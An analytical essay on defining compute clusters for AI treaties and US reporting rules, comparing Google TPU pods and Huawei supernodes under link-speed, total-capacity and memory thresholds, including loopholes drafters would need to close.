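Many of these groups are probably small. Zuo and colleagues used records of real jobs to simulate future demand for groups of accelerators that must sit in the same supernode. In one case, the average group had about 10 packages, and a 384-package supernode could keep more than 94% of its accelerators allocated, enough for roughly 36 groups at a time. A 224-package supernode kept less than 91% allocated because more of its accelerators were left in gaps too small for the next group. A larger supernode can therefore be used more fully even if no customer needs all of it, so its size is weak evidence of the size of the jobs it runs.

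### Packets instead of mirrors

Huawei's switches read the destination address on each packet, a small block of data, and send it out through the right port. In Google's system, the TPUs do this instead of the optical switches. Both systems move data in packets, but only Google's has to change its physical paths to form a new group.

In the earlier example, Google changed 32 light paths to merge two cubes. Huawei could merge two groups of nodes without changing any, because the cables and switches that connect the groups are already in place. The software only has to give the accelerators permission to use them and tell the program that they are available. An inspector who compared photographs of every cable from before and after the merger would see no difference.

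Huawei's logical supernodes are also less separated from each other than Google's slices, because they share the same switches and only software settings keep their traffic apart. But Huawei's upper limit is easy to see from the cabling. All 48 nodes have permanent links to the communication racks, so the Unified Bus can connect at most 384 packages in one group, whatever the current settings are.

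### A mesh for larger supernodes

CloudMatrix384 sends all Unified Bus traffic through switches, which becomes expensive in larger machines. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, present Huawei's design for a successor with far fewer of them. They measured the traffic in a training run of one of Huawei's own models and found that tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which splits up long texts, produced about 97% of it. Nearly all of this can stay among neighbouring accelerators. The design therefore spends most of its capacity on short links and gets wider as follows:

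| Level | How it is joined | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Board | A direct link between every pair | 8 |
| Rack | Eight boards, with direct links between boards | 64 |
| Pod | Sixteen racks in a 4×4 grid, with direct links along each row and column | 1,024 |
| SuperPod | Several pods, joined by large packet switches | Up to 8,192 |
| Data-centre network | Many SuperPods, joined by further switches | 100,000 or more |

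About 87% of the cables are copper and roughly a metre long. Huawei estimates that the design needs 98% fewer large switches than a fully switched network and trains models at most 7% more slowly. That comparison rests on a simulator that its engineers matched to prototype hardware. Liao and colleagues also say the torus, Google's usual layout, is poorly suited to jobs in which every accelerator sends data to every other. Google seems to see the same weakness for some uses, since it chose a different layout, Boardfly, for TPU 8i.

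Above 1,024 accelerators, Huawei chose switches over direct links so that cloud operators could divide a SuperPod to suit their customers and still give each part its full bandwidth. Google also aimed for flexible grouping. Each rack has a spare 65th accelerator, which takes over when one of the other 64 fails. A full pod would therefore contain 1,040 accelerators, of which 1,024 work at a time.

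The contrast with Google may be less clear for the Atlas 950. Tao reports that its interconnect cabinets contain optical circuit switches, whereas the UB-Mesh design has packet switches there. Xu speaks of "all-optical interconnect", which could simply mean optical fibres between packet switches. If Tao is right, regrouping a large Atlas 950 might involve both changing software settings and moving mirrors in the optical switches. A single trade report is weak evidence, though, and it doesn't affect the comparison for CloudMatrix384.

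### Announced and delivered systems

In September 2025, Xu announced two much larger supernodes. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have up to 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets and go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Atlas 960 SuperPoD would follow a year later with up to 15,488 accelerators in 220 cabinets. He also announced "SuperClusters" made of many supernodes. The first would combine 64 Atlas 950s, or 524,288 accelerators. Days later, Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) said that the CloudMatrix service would grow from 384 cards (accelerator packages) to 8,192.

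The Atlas 950 that Huawei has put on sale is an eighth of that size. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei first publicly showed a real one in July 2026, with 1,024 accelerators. In September, TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) described the cloud version as a 1,024-card cluster too. It was due to open in China on 30 September, and overseas customers have been able to use it since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a separate Ascend 950DT cluster, which cost about $150 million, began operating in China for foreign clients in mid-November.

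Sources disagree about whether the limit is 1,024 accelerators. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (Dong and Bai, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives that figure as the maximum for the Atlas 950 generation. Tao, writing a month earlier, gives 8,192. Both could be right if 1,024 is the largest version on sale and 8,192 is what the design allows. The delivered machine has 16 compute cabinets of 64 accelerators, which is one pod in the UB-Mesh design, so Huawei could build it without the large switches that join pods. Because the name "Atlas 950" fits both sizes, a declaration of the largest possible configuration would have to depend on whether those switches are present.

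Huawei has also changed its plans for the next generation. In September 2026, it unveiled the Atlas 960E, which holds up to 4,096 accelerators. It would match the computing power announced for the 8,192-accelerator Atlas 950, because each Ascend 960 chip is about twice as powerful as the Atlas 950's chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the first Ascend 960 chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, ahead of schedule. It is unclear whether the 960E will replace the 15,488-accelerator Atlas 960 or be sold beside it.

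| System | Accelerators announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix384) | 384 | More than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | In commercial use, with 1,024 in the version on sale |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | More than 520,000 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | Unveiled; first chips due in early 2027 |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 |
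| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | More than a million | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 |

A treaty today would therefore deal most often with the older system. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, more than 750 by July 2026 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. If all of them are full size, they contain at least 384,000 packages.

"SuperPoD", Huawei's English name for a supernode, is no better than Google's "pod" as a unit of declaration. Huawei uses it for the Atlas 850, which starts as a single server with eight accelerators and can grow to 128 servers with 1,024, and also for the TaiShan 950, which is built from ordinary processors.

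### What publishing the specification changes

Huawei released the technical specification for UnifiedBus 2.0 (previously spelled "Unified Bus") alongside the new machines. Huawei (2025) says in *Huawei Launches Open-Access SuperPoD Architecture for All-Scenario Computing* that other firms may use its reference design for supernodes and build products from its accelerator modules, servers and boards. It has also published the operating-system code that supports the interconnect.

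Huawei's release of the version 2.0 specification makes Unified Bus less proprietary, mainly at the protocol level. Inspectors could now, in principle, build their own instruments to read the traffic. But the more than 1,000 older supernodes use version 1.0. A specification also cannot show how an operator has grouped the accelerators in a particular building. That depends on control software such as MatrixCompute, which Huawei did not list among the things it was opening.

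Independent suppliers may eventually make UnifiedBus components. Xu said he hoped they would, but that does not show that a rival switch is close to market. Wider adoption would also create new work, because supernodes assembled by other firms might not come in Huawei's standard sizes.

UnifiedBus may also connect supernodes to each other. Xu recommends that customers join supernodes into SuperClusters with UnifiedBus over Ethernet, which carries Huawei's protocol through ordinary Ethernet switches. A treaty that defined a cluster as all the accelerators joined by UnifiedBus would then count 64 supernodes as one cluster, even though the links between supernodes are slower than the links within each one.

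Sales records are more promising for Huawei's supernodes than for Google's in-house systems, because Huawei sells whole supernodes and had more than 20 customers for them by September 2025. Records of outside suppliers' optical module shipments may become less useful to inspectors estimating a supernode's size. Huawei (2026) reports in *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* that the Atlas 960E replaces 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of the company's own Hi-ONE units, which turn electrical signals into light close to the chip.

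## Defining a cluster by the speed of its links

One way to define a cluster is to pick a speed and treat all machines joined by faster links as one unit. The US government did this in a 2023 executive order and proposed a revised version in 2024. Neither applies today, but a treaty drafter might well start from their wording. That wording gives conflicting answers for both Google's and Huawei's systems.

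### The order of 2023 and the proposal of 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. Until the department wrote its own definition, theaforementioned term meant machines that were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, counting operations on 16-bit numbers.

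In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. The text in the Federal Register (2024) differs from the order in several ways:

| | Order of 2023 | Proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity (operations per second) | 10^20 | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
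| Who reports | Those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster | Those "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, or planning to within six months |

"Without sparsity" rules out the doubled figures that chipmakers quote for chips that can skip over zeros. The other two changes matter more here. Raising the link speed narrows the definition by leaving out machines with slower links, while dropping the location condition widens it to include clusters spread over several buildings or cities. The Bureau gave no reason for either change. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

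President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a US Code note reproduced by CounselStack. The Bureau had not issued a final rule by then and seems not to have issued one since. The revocation did not by itself remove the proposal's legal basis, because the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies.

### A cluster as a connected component

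The word "transitively" largely determines what counts as a cluster in both texts. It means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of links, each faster than the threshold, connects them, however many machines lie between them. In a graph whose points are machines and whose lines are links faster than the threshold, each cluster is a connected component. In symbols, let s(x, y) be the speed of the link between machines x and y, and let T be the threshold. Machines u and v are in the same cluster if there is a chain u = x₀, x₁, …, xₖ = v in which s(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) > T at every step.

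Suppose five machines are connected in a row, with links of 400 Gbit/s from A to B, 200 from B to C, 400 from C to D and 100 from D to E.

| Threshold | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Over 100 Gbit/s | A, B, C and D together; E alone |
| Over 300 Gbit/s | A and B together; C and D together; E alone |

Under the order, A and D share a cluster although no link joins them directly. E is outside the cluster because its link runs at exactly 100 Gbit/s, and the order counts only links faster than that. Under the proposal, the link from B to C no longer counts and the cluster splits in two.

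This definition has advantages for a treaty. Every machine falls into exactly one cluster, so it cannot be counted twice in a declaration. Raising the threshold can split clusters but never merge them. Two inspectors with the same map and threshold will draw the same boundaries.

Most data-centre machines connect to switches rather than directly to one another, so the map has to show switches as points too, though they add nothing to the cluster's capacity. In Google's pods, some of the lines also change whenever the mirrors move, so the parties would have to agree on when to draw the map.

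More seriously, the definition ignores how many machines share a link. Suppose a single 400 Gbit/s fibre connects two halls of 10,000 accelerators each. Both American texts would treat the fibre as fast enough, but if every accelerator in one hall used it at once, each would get 0.04 Gbit/s. The order at least limited a cluster to a single data centre. Under the proposal, one fast fibre between two cities could merge two campuses if it counted as "data center networking". Google's entire fleet might then count as one cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google's Jupiter network also carries very large training runs that span several sites.

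A drafter could fix this by counting two groups of accelerators as one cluster only if the capacity between them, divided by the number of accelerators in the smaller group, exceeds the threshold. The two halls would then count separately. However, an inspector could no longer just read the speed of one port and would need a map of the whole network. The narrowest point of an arbitrary network is also hard to compute, although most data-centre networks are regular enough that it is clear from the design.

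### Speed per link, chip or server

Neither text says what has to run at more than 100 or 300 Gbit/s. It could be a single link, all the links of one chip, or all the network ports of one server. "Machines" suggests servers, since few engineers would call a chip a machine. But most proposals for AI treaties treat a cluster as a set of accelerators, and a drafter who does the same would naturally measure speed per accelerator.

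The texts also don't specify whether a link's speed should count traffic in one direction or both. Makers of network equipment normally quote the speed in one direction, so a 400 Gbit/s port can send and receive 400 Gbit/s at the same time. Chipmakers often add the two directions together. Nvidia advertises 900 gigabytes a second for the H100's NVLink connections, which is 450 each way.

On a strict reading, an owner could also keep any two groups of machines from counting as one cluster by connecting them with many slow cables instead of a few fast ones. If a technician lays a second 200 Gbit/s cable from B to C, the two machines can exchange 400 Gbit/s, but neither cable exceeds 300 Gbit/s.

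### Virgo at 350 or 700 gigabits

Google's Virgo network, which joins whole superpods, is a useful test. Siman-Tov and Singh say it can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips with up to 47 petabits per second of "non-blocking bi-sectional bandwidth". Their announcement doesn't give the bandwidth per chip, so one has to calculate it.

Bisection bandwidth is the total capacity across a line that cuts the network into two equal halves, which here have 67,000 chips each. Since Virgo is non-blocking, all the chips in one half can send to the other half at full speed. If 47 petabits per second is the capacity in one direction, each chip can send 47,000,000 ÷ 67,000, or about 700 Gbit/s. If it is the sum of both directions, all 134,000 chips share it, and each can send about 350 Gbit/s.

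Both figures exceed 300 Gbit/s, so Virgo would join all 134,000 chips into one cluster under both the order and the proposal, though the lower figure exceeds the proposal's threshold by only about a sixth. Measuring each link separately could change the answer, because Virgo has several independent switching planes. Siman-Tov and Singh don't say how many. If each chip divided its traffic evenly over four planes, each link would carry about 88 or 175 Gbit/s. Links of 175 Gbit/s would join the superpods under the order but not the proposal, and links of 88 Gbit/s would not join them under either.

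The same arithmetic gives less consistent answers for the previous generation of TPUs. Virgo provides up to four times as much bandwidth per chip, which suggests that the older chips had roughly 88 or 175 Gbit/s each, both below 300. If four chips share a server, as they do in TPU v4, the server has about 350 or 700 Gbit/s and exceeds both thresholds. Two older superpods might therefore be one cluster or two, depending on whether the inspector counts chips or servers.

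### CloudMatrix384 at 200 or 400 gigabits

For Huawei, link speed matters most between supernodes, because a single supernode is far below the American threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that an Ascend 910C package performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the 384 packages in a supernode perform about 3 × 10^17, or 0.3% of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 334 supernodes, about a third of all those Huawei had deployed by September 2026. Whether anyone had to report such a group would depend on whether the links between the supernodes were fast enough to make it one cluster.

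Those links belong to the RDMA plane, where Huawei's engineers give each 910C die its own interface with up to 200 Gbit/s in one direction, or 400 Gbit/s per package. The order's threshold is below both figures, and the proposal's is between them. The table below applies the same test to all three of the supernode's networks, counting one direction only.

| Network | Measured per | Gbit/s | Over 100? | Over 300? |
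|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA plane | Die | 200 | Yes | No |
| RDMA plane | Package | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| RDMA plane | Server | 3,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Unified Bus plane | Link | 224 | Yes | No |
| Unified Bus plane | Package | 3,136 | Yes | Yes |
| VPC plane | Package | 50 | No | No |
| VPC plane | Server | 400 | Yes | Yes |

Under the proposal, an owner who counted dies could claim the 334 supernodes were separate clusters, each far too small to report. An inspector who counted packages would find a single cluster above the threshold. If the parties counted bandwidth in both directions, each die would have 400 Gbit/s and the owner's argument would fail.

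Each die connects to the Unified Bus through seven links of 224 Gbit/s each. If the proposal's threshold applied to single links, the supernode's fastest network would fall below it, and the 384 packages would not count as one cluster.

Counting per server solves that problem but creates another. Each server has a 400 Gbit/s link to the VPC plane, which leads to the rest of the data centre. By that measure, even the connection to storage would be fast enough to merge supernodes into one cluster, which could also take in every other server in the building with an equally fast network card. Of the available choices, one-way speed per package, summed over all the links of one network, seems to give the most sensible results for CloudMatrix384.

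### Is Unified Bus "data center networking"?

Both texts refer to "data center networking", although one passage of the 2024 notice says only "networking". An owner could argue that the phrase covers Ethernet and similar networks between servers, but not chip-to-chip links such as NVLink, Google's TPU links and Unified Bus. Google's vocabulary gives this argument some support, since Siman-Tov and Singh call Virgo a "data center fabric" and describe the links within a pod as a separate "scale-up domain".

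The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar question when it defined supercomputers for export control. A commenter asked what "closely coupled compute cores" meant and whether the type of interconnect mattered. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, connected by "a high-speed interconnect such as Infiniband or Ethernet", and that computers connected over long distances through the internet would not qualify. Infiniband and Ethernet are both open standards that several companies could supply, and the Bureau did not mention proprietary links.

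The narrow reading might make no difference for a TPU 8t superpod, because its chips are also connected through Virgo, which would count. But an owner could exploit that reading by giving the servers only 100 Gbit/s ports to the data-centre network. Since the TPU links wouldn't count, the superpod would then legally consist of thousands of clusters with a few chips each.

Huawei's newer chips make the distinction harder to apply, even in good faith. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists 18 ports on the Ascend 950, which together carry 2,016 gigabytes a second of Unified Bus traffic, counting both directions. Two of the ports can instead carry 400 Gbit/s of Unified Bus over Ethernet. The same port might therefore be a chip-to-chip link in one installation and part of the data-centre network in another. A treaty could avoid disputes over such ports by counting every link that can carry data between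 accelerators, whatever protocol it uses.

### Buying a cluster or joining one

The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, whereas the proposal's duty arose only on "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Because software can regroup accelerators, this difference could determine whether a cluster is ever reported.

Suppose a company owns two groups of accelerators, each with a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, and the links between them are slower than the threshold. It has nothing to report. It then raises the speed of those links above the threshold, and the two groups become one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20. The company has not acquired or come into possession of any hardware. A regulator would presumably say that it had "developed" a cluster, and this seems the better reading, because a reportable cluster now exists. But the proposal doesn't define "developing",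 and the company could reply that the word means designing and building a cluster, which it did years ago. This argument would not arise if the proposal used "possess", as the order does.

The timetable would also have suited purchases better than regroupings of accelerators. Every quarter, companies would have notified the Bureau of what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. A cluster that existed for one week in May would have belonged in the notification due on 15 July. The detailed answers might have arrived in mid-August, and the owner could have regrouped the accelerators many times by then.

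A commenter on the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 export rule pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the supercomputer threshold and "quietly" upgrade it later with parts from somebody else, which would make the buyer's statement about how it would use the machine out of date. The Bureau answered that exporters should assess the information that reached them in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted customers. That may be reasonable for a seller, who no longer sees the machine after delivery, but the owner of a cluster knows when its links change and could report it.

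### Clusters that stay in use

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told the Bureau in October 2024 that the proposed text was unclear about a company's duties for a cluster it had already reported and still ran. It wanted companies to be able to confirm that the cluster was still operating without repeating the details. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked whether companies would have to keep reporting clusters "in continuous use". Both groups also wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. They said the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, was far too low.

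Their confusion was understandable. The introduction to the Federal Register notice says a company must keep filing for as long as it meets the reporting requirements. But the draft regulation lets a company stop once it has reported no new "applicable activities" for seven quarters in a row, and keeping a cluster is not one of those activities. On a literal reading, a company could report a large cluster once, file seven quarterly statements that it had no new activities, and then run the cluster for years without reporting it again.

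That may be acceptable for a government that only wants to know who is expanding. But a treaty inspector needs to know what exists on the day of a visit, which would require a list of all current clusters. A short quarterly confirmation, like the one CCIA suggested, would keep that list up to date with little effort.

### The chip-level speed limit of 2022

The United States had tried a link-speed test on single chips a year before the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The main restriction applied to chips that met both a performance threshold and a link-speed threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more. The total counted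 all inputs and outputs in both directions, except connections to the chip's working memory. A lighter category of control began at 150 gigabytes a second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*.

This wording answers most of the questions that the 2023 order left open. It defines the speed per chip, as the total across all links in both directions. It also covers links switched off in software, because a chip whose maker had only disabled some of its links that way would still be "programmable to have" the higher speed. The order could have used all of this wording.

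Nvidia got around the rule even though it was precise. The company's A100, with links running at 600 gigabytes a second, was just fast enough to be covered. Nvidia responded with the A800 for the Chinese market, which was nearly the same chip with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later with the H800, a version of the H100 with the same limit. The slower links were inconvenient, but software could partly compensate for them. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, ran its V3 and R1 models on groups of up to 144 H800s, spread over 18 servers.

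In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the speed test. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a chip now came under control if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is roughly a chip's performance divided by its area. Baker McKenzie says the aim was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau as saying it had to act because chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

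President Biden signed the order that defined clusters by the speed of their links on 30 October 2023, five days after the new export rule appeared in the Federal Register. The two decisions are less contradictory than they seem, because the tests had different purposes. The export test used speed to decide which chips a company could sell, and Nvidia needed to change only one part of its design to comply. Under the order, speed determined which installed machines belonged together. An owner could escape that test only by slowing the links between its own machines or finding a reading of the text under which they were already slow enough.

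### How much slower links would cost an owner

The case for a speed test in a treaty depends partly on how much an owner would lose by staying below the threshold. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B allows a rough estimate. Each copy of the model occupied 128 accelerators, so each accelerator held about 3.2 billion weights. If a weight change takes two bytes, each accelerator had 6.3 gigabytes of changes to combine with those of the other copies. With the usual method, it sends about twice that amount, or roughly 100 gigabits, once per training step.

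This exchange takes a quarter of a second at 400 Gbit/s, one second at 100 Gbit/s and four seconds at 25 Gbit/s. A step in a run of this size lasts several seconds, and much of the exchange can overlap with the arithmetic. An owner could therefore hold the links between copies at 100 Gbit/s, declare 128 clusters of 128 accelerators each, and train the same model with little delay. The calculation leaves out congestion and other practical losses, so the real delay would be longer. But it suggests that splitting a cluster to avoid either American threshold would not slow training very much. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train across distant sites, which is consistent with this.

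A threshold of 300 Gbit/s is especially awkward because many of the networks between groups of accelerators now run at a few hundred Gbit/s per chip. Small differences in wording then decide whether a network qualifies, as they do for Huawei's RDMA plane. A threshold of about 1,000 Gbit/s per package would avoid this, since the fastest links in both Meta's servers and CloudMatrix384 run at more than 3,000 Gbit/s. It would identify scale-up domains quite reliably, but it would also split Meta's network of 24,576 accelerators into 3,072 clusters of eight.

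A low threshold has fewer problems. MIRI's draft treaty uses 25 Gbit/s, and every figure worked out above for Google and Huawei exceeds that, whether one counts links, dies, packages or servers. A low threshold would also need revising less often. Virgo's bandwidth per chip rose up to fourfold in one generation, and the American threshold tripled in less than a year, but faster hardware would still exceed a low limit. However, a 25 Gbit/s threshold would count almost everything in a modern data centre as one cluster, including machines that never train a model together. It can still exclude a thousand accelerators in a thousand offices with ordinary internet connections, but inspectors could not use it to tell where one cluster ends and the next begins inside a Google or Huawei data centre.

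## Defining a cluster by its total computing capacity

A treaty can define a cluster by the combined peak speed of its chips, rather than by the edge of its network, and require a declaration once that total passes a limit. Moving the mirrors in an optical switch or changing software permissions does not change this total. A TPU v4 pod has the same capacity whether Google runs it as one slice or as 64, and so does a CloudMatrix384 however Huawei's software divides it. The parties still have to agree on which chips to add together and how to rate each one.

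### MIRI's covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty applies to any "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 TFLOP/s). Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if their hosts can exchange data at more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. The 25 Gbit/s is a sum over all the links between hosts, so an owner could not get under it by replacing one fast cable with many slow ones. Slowing the links between machines in the same place would not exempt them either, because their location alone makes them count as networked.

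Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes chips that are not networked, so a company with one H100 in each of 17 cities would have a covered cluster. That is probably not the intention, since the draft by Scher and colleagues lets smaller stockpiles stay undeclared as long as nobody combines or networks them to exceed the limit.

*Article II*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses the same definition. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues against building superintelligence. Its examples of covered clusters are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, CloudMatrix384, "a pod with 32 TPUv6e chips" and every supercomputer. Two H100 servers would not be enough because they have exactly 16 chips, and a covered cluster must exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The TPU example uses "pod" differently from Google. *Does Distributed Training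 Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study of training across many small sites, lists a full TPU v6e pod at 256 chips, so Google would probably call 32 of them a slice. Those 32 chips are still well over the limit, at nearly 30 H100-equivalents.

Under Article V of the draft, each party would register the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the chips in its covered clusters, and update the register at least every 90 days. Each party would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Regrouping a pod with mirrors moves no chips, so it would require no notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. An Ironwood superpod would therefore appear in the register with all 9,216 installed chips, regardless of how many Google could use at once.

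### Working out total processing performance

The draft also expresses capacity as total processing performance (TPP), a rating that US export rules use as well:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, without sparsity. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 can perform 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

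The limit for a cluster is 16 times the TPP of one H100, or 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. In TFLOP/s, it is 16 × 990 = 15,840. The TPP of one H100 is therefore the same number as the speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s. They match only because the limit happens to be 16 chips and the numbers have 16 bits, but a declaration that left out the unit could be wrong by a factor of 16.

Rahman gives a TPU v4 chip's performance as 275 TFLOP/s. A 64-chip cube therefore has 17,600 TFLOP/s, or 17.8 H100-equivalents, which is 11% over the limit. A full pod has about 1,138 H100-equivalents. Every TPU v4 cube would count as a covered cluster on its own, so Google could not get below the limit by declaring each cube separately.

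The US government uses TPP to decide which chips companies may sell to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in effect since 15 January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. These limits apply to each chip, regardless of the network the buyer puts it in. But according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants must also submit a total TPP for each item they export, which they calculate by adding the TPP of each integrated circuit.

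Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth. A treaty body could use similar tests to rate each type of chip once, and inspectors would then only need to identify and count the chips. However, the American tests cover chips for export from the United States, so they would not provide a rating for Huawei's chips.

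### How fast is an Ascend 910C?

Zuo and colleagues give the 910C a peak of 376 TFLOP/s per die, or 752 per package, in 16-bit arithmetic. When it reads a user's prompt, each package processes 6,688 tokens (fragments of words) a second, which they say is 4.45 for each TFLOP/s of its peak speed. Dividing 6,688 by 4.45 gives a peak of about 1,503 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit arithmetic they used, or about 752 in 16-bit arithmetic. The match shows that Huawei's engineers used the same peak throughout their paper, but it isn't an independent measurement of that peak.

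Others give different figures. Tom's Hardware puts the package at 780 TFLOP/s, and Rahman's totals imply only 600.

| Source | TFLOP/s per package | H100-equivalents in CloudMatrix384 | H100-equivalents in three of its servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | 600 | 233 | 14.5 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 752 | 292 | 18.2 |
| Tom's Hardware | 780 | 303 | 18.9 |

The disagreement doesn't change whether a whole supernode is covered, because even the lowest figure puts it at more than 14 times the limit. But three servers with eight packages each would be covered at 752 or 780 TFLOP/s per package and exempt at 600. The 752 figure seems the most reliable, since it comes from the engineers who built the system.

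Even a maker's own rating can change for reasons that have little to do with the hardware. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the official peak rose by 80 TFLOP/s between Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 and 910B chips. About a quarter of the increase appears to come from a change in how Huawei calculates the peak. A treaty would therefore need to specify how to calculate the peak as well as set a limit.

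### The memory limit of April 2026

In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit. As worded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the definition now also covers a cluster whose accelerators have more memory than 16 H100s (16 × 80 = 1,280 GB), even if the cluster does not exceed the other limit.

The change responds to progress in training over slow links. MIRI had chosen 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, and developers generally considered slower connections impractical for training. In DiLoCo, a family of methods dating from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes. A developer might now spread a forbidden training run over many groups of chips, each below the limit. The original definition prohibited this, because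 chips networked for a shared workload count as one cluster, but inspectors who found one small group might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger cluster.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how well such a run would work. It starts with the number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η, between 0 and 1:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_local is the computing that a single conventional cluster would need to achieve the same training. Several losses determine η. Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2–10% of the work, and compressing the exchanged data wastes about another 1%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging the changes made by many copies, which wastes between 10% and 85% of the work. There is a further loss if one copy has to be split across several sites.

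The simulator then applies a separate penalty, χ, when the developer has to train a model that is too small for the amount of computing spent on it. A site with little memory can incur this penalty because it can hold only a small model. The 80 GB version of Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed. Fifty A100s stay just under the capacity limit and have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s.

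According to Rahman, the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits in one undeclared group from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To produce a model of the same quality, a developer would need about five times as many groups. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a run of 10^25 operations by roughly 50%. MIRI had announced a month earlier that the change "nearly doubles" the cost. Neither increase would likely stop a determined state. The number of sites probably matters more, since each additional site needs equipment and staff, and any of the staff might report it.

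These estimates go well beyond the available experiments. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models of at most 16 billion weights, with at most 16 copies, and extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published DiLoCo-type run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the 10^24 that MIRI's draft would allow, though it matched or exceeded several of the simulator's assumptions. Rahman considers the exact figures uncertain for the largest runs but is confident that training across small sites can exceed the limits in current proposals.

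### Which chips the memory limit affects

The table shows how many chips of each type an owner could keep in one place without having a covered cluster. It uses Rahman's figures for every chip except the Ascend 910C, whose speed and memory figures come from Zuo and colleagues.

| Chip | TFLOP/s (16-bit) | Memory (GB) | Most chips under the capacity limit | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
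| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 57 | 40 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 95 | 34 | 13 |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 21 | 10 |

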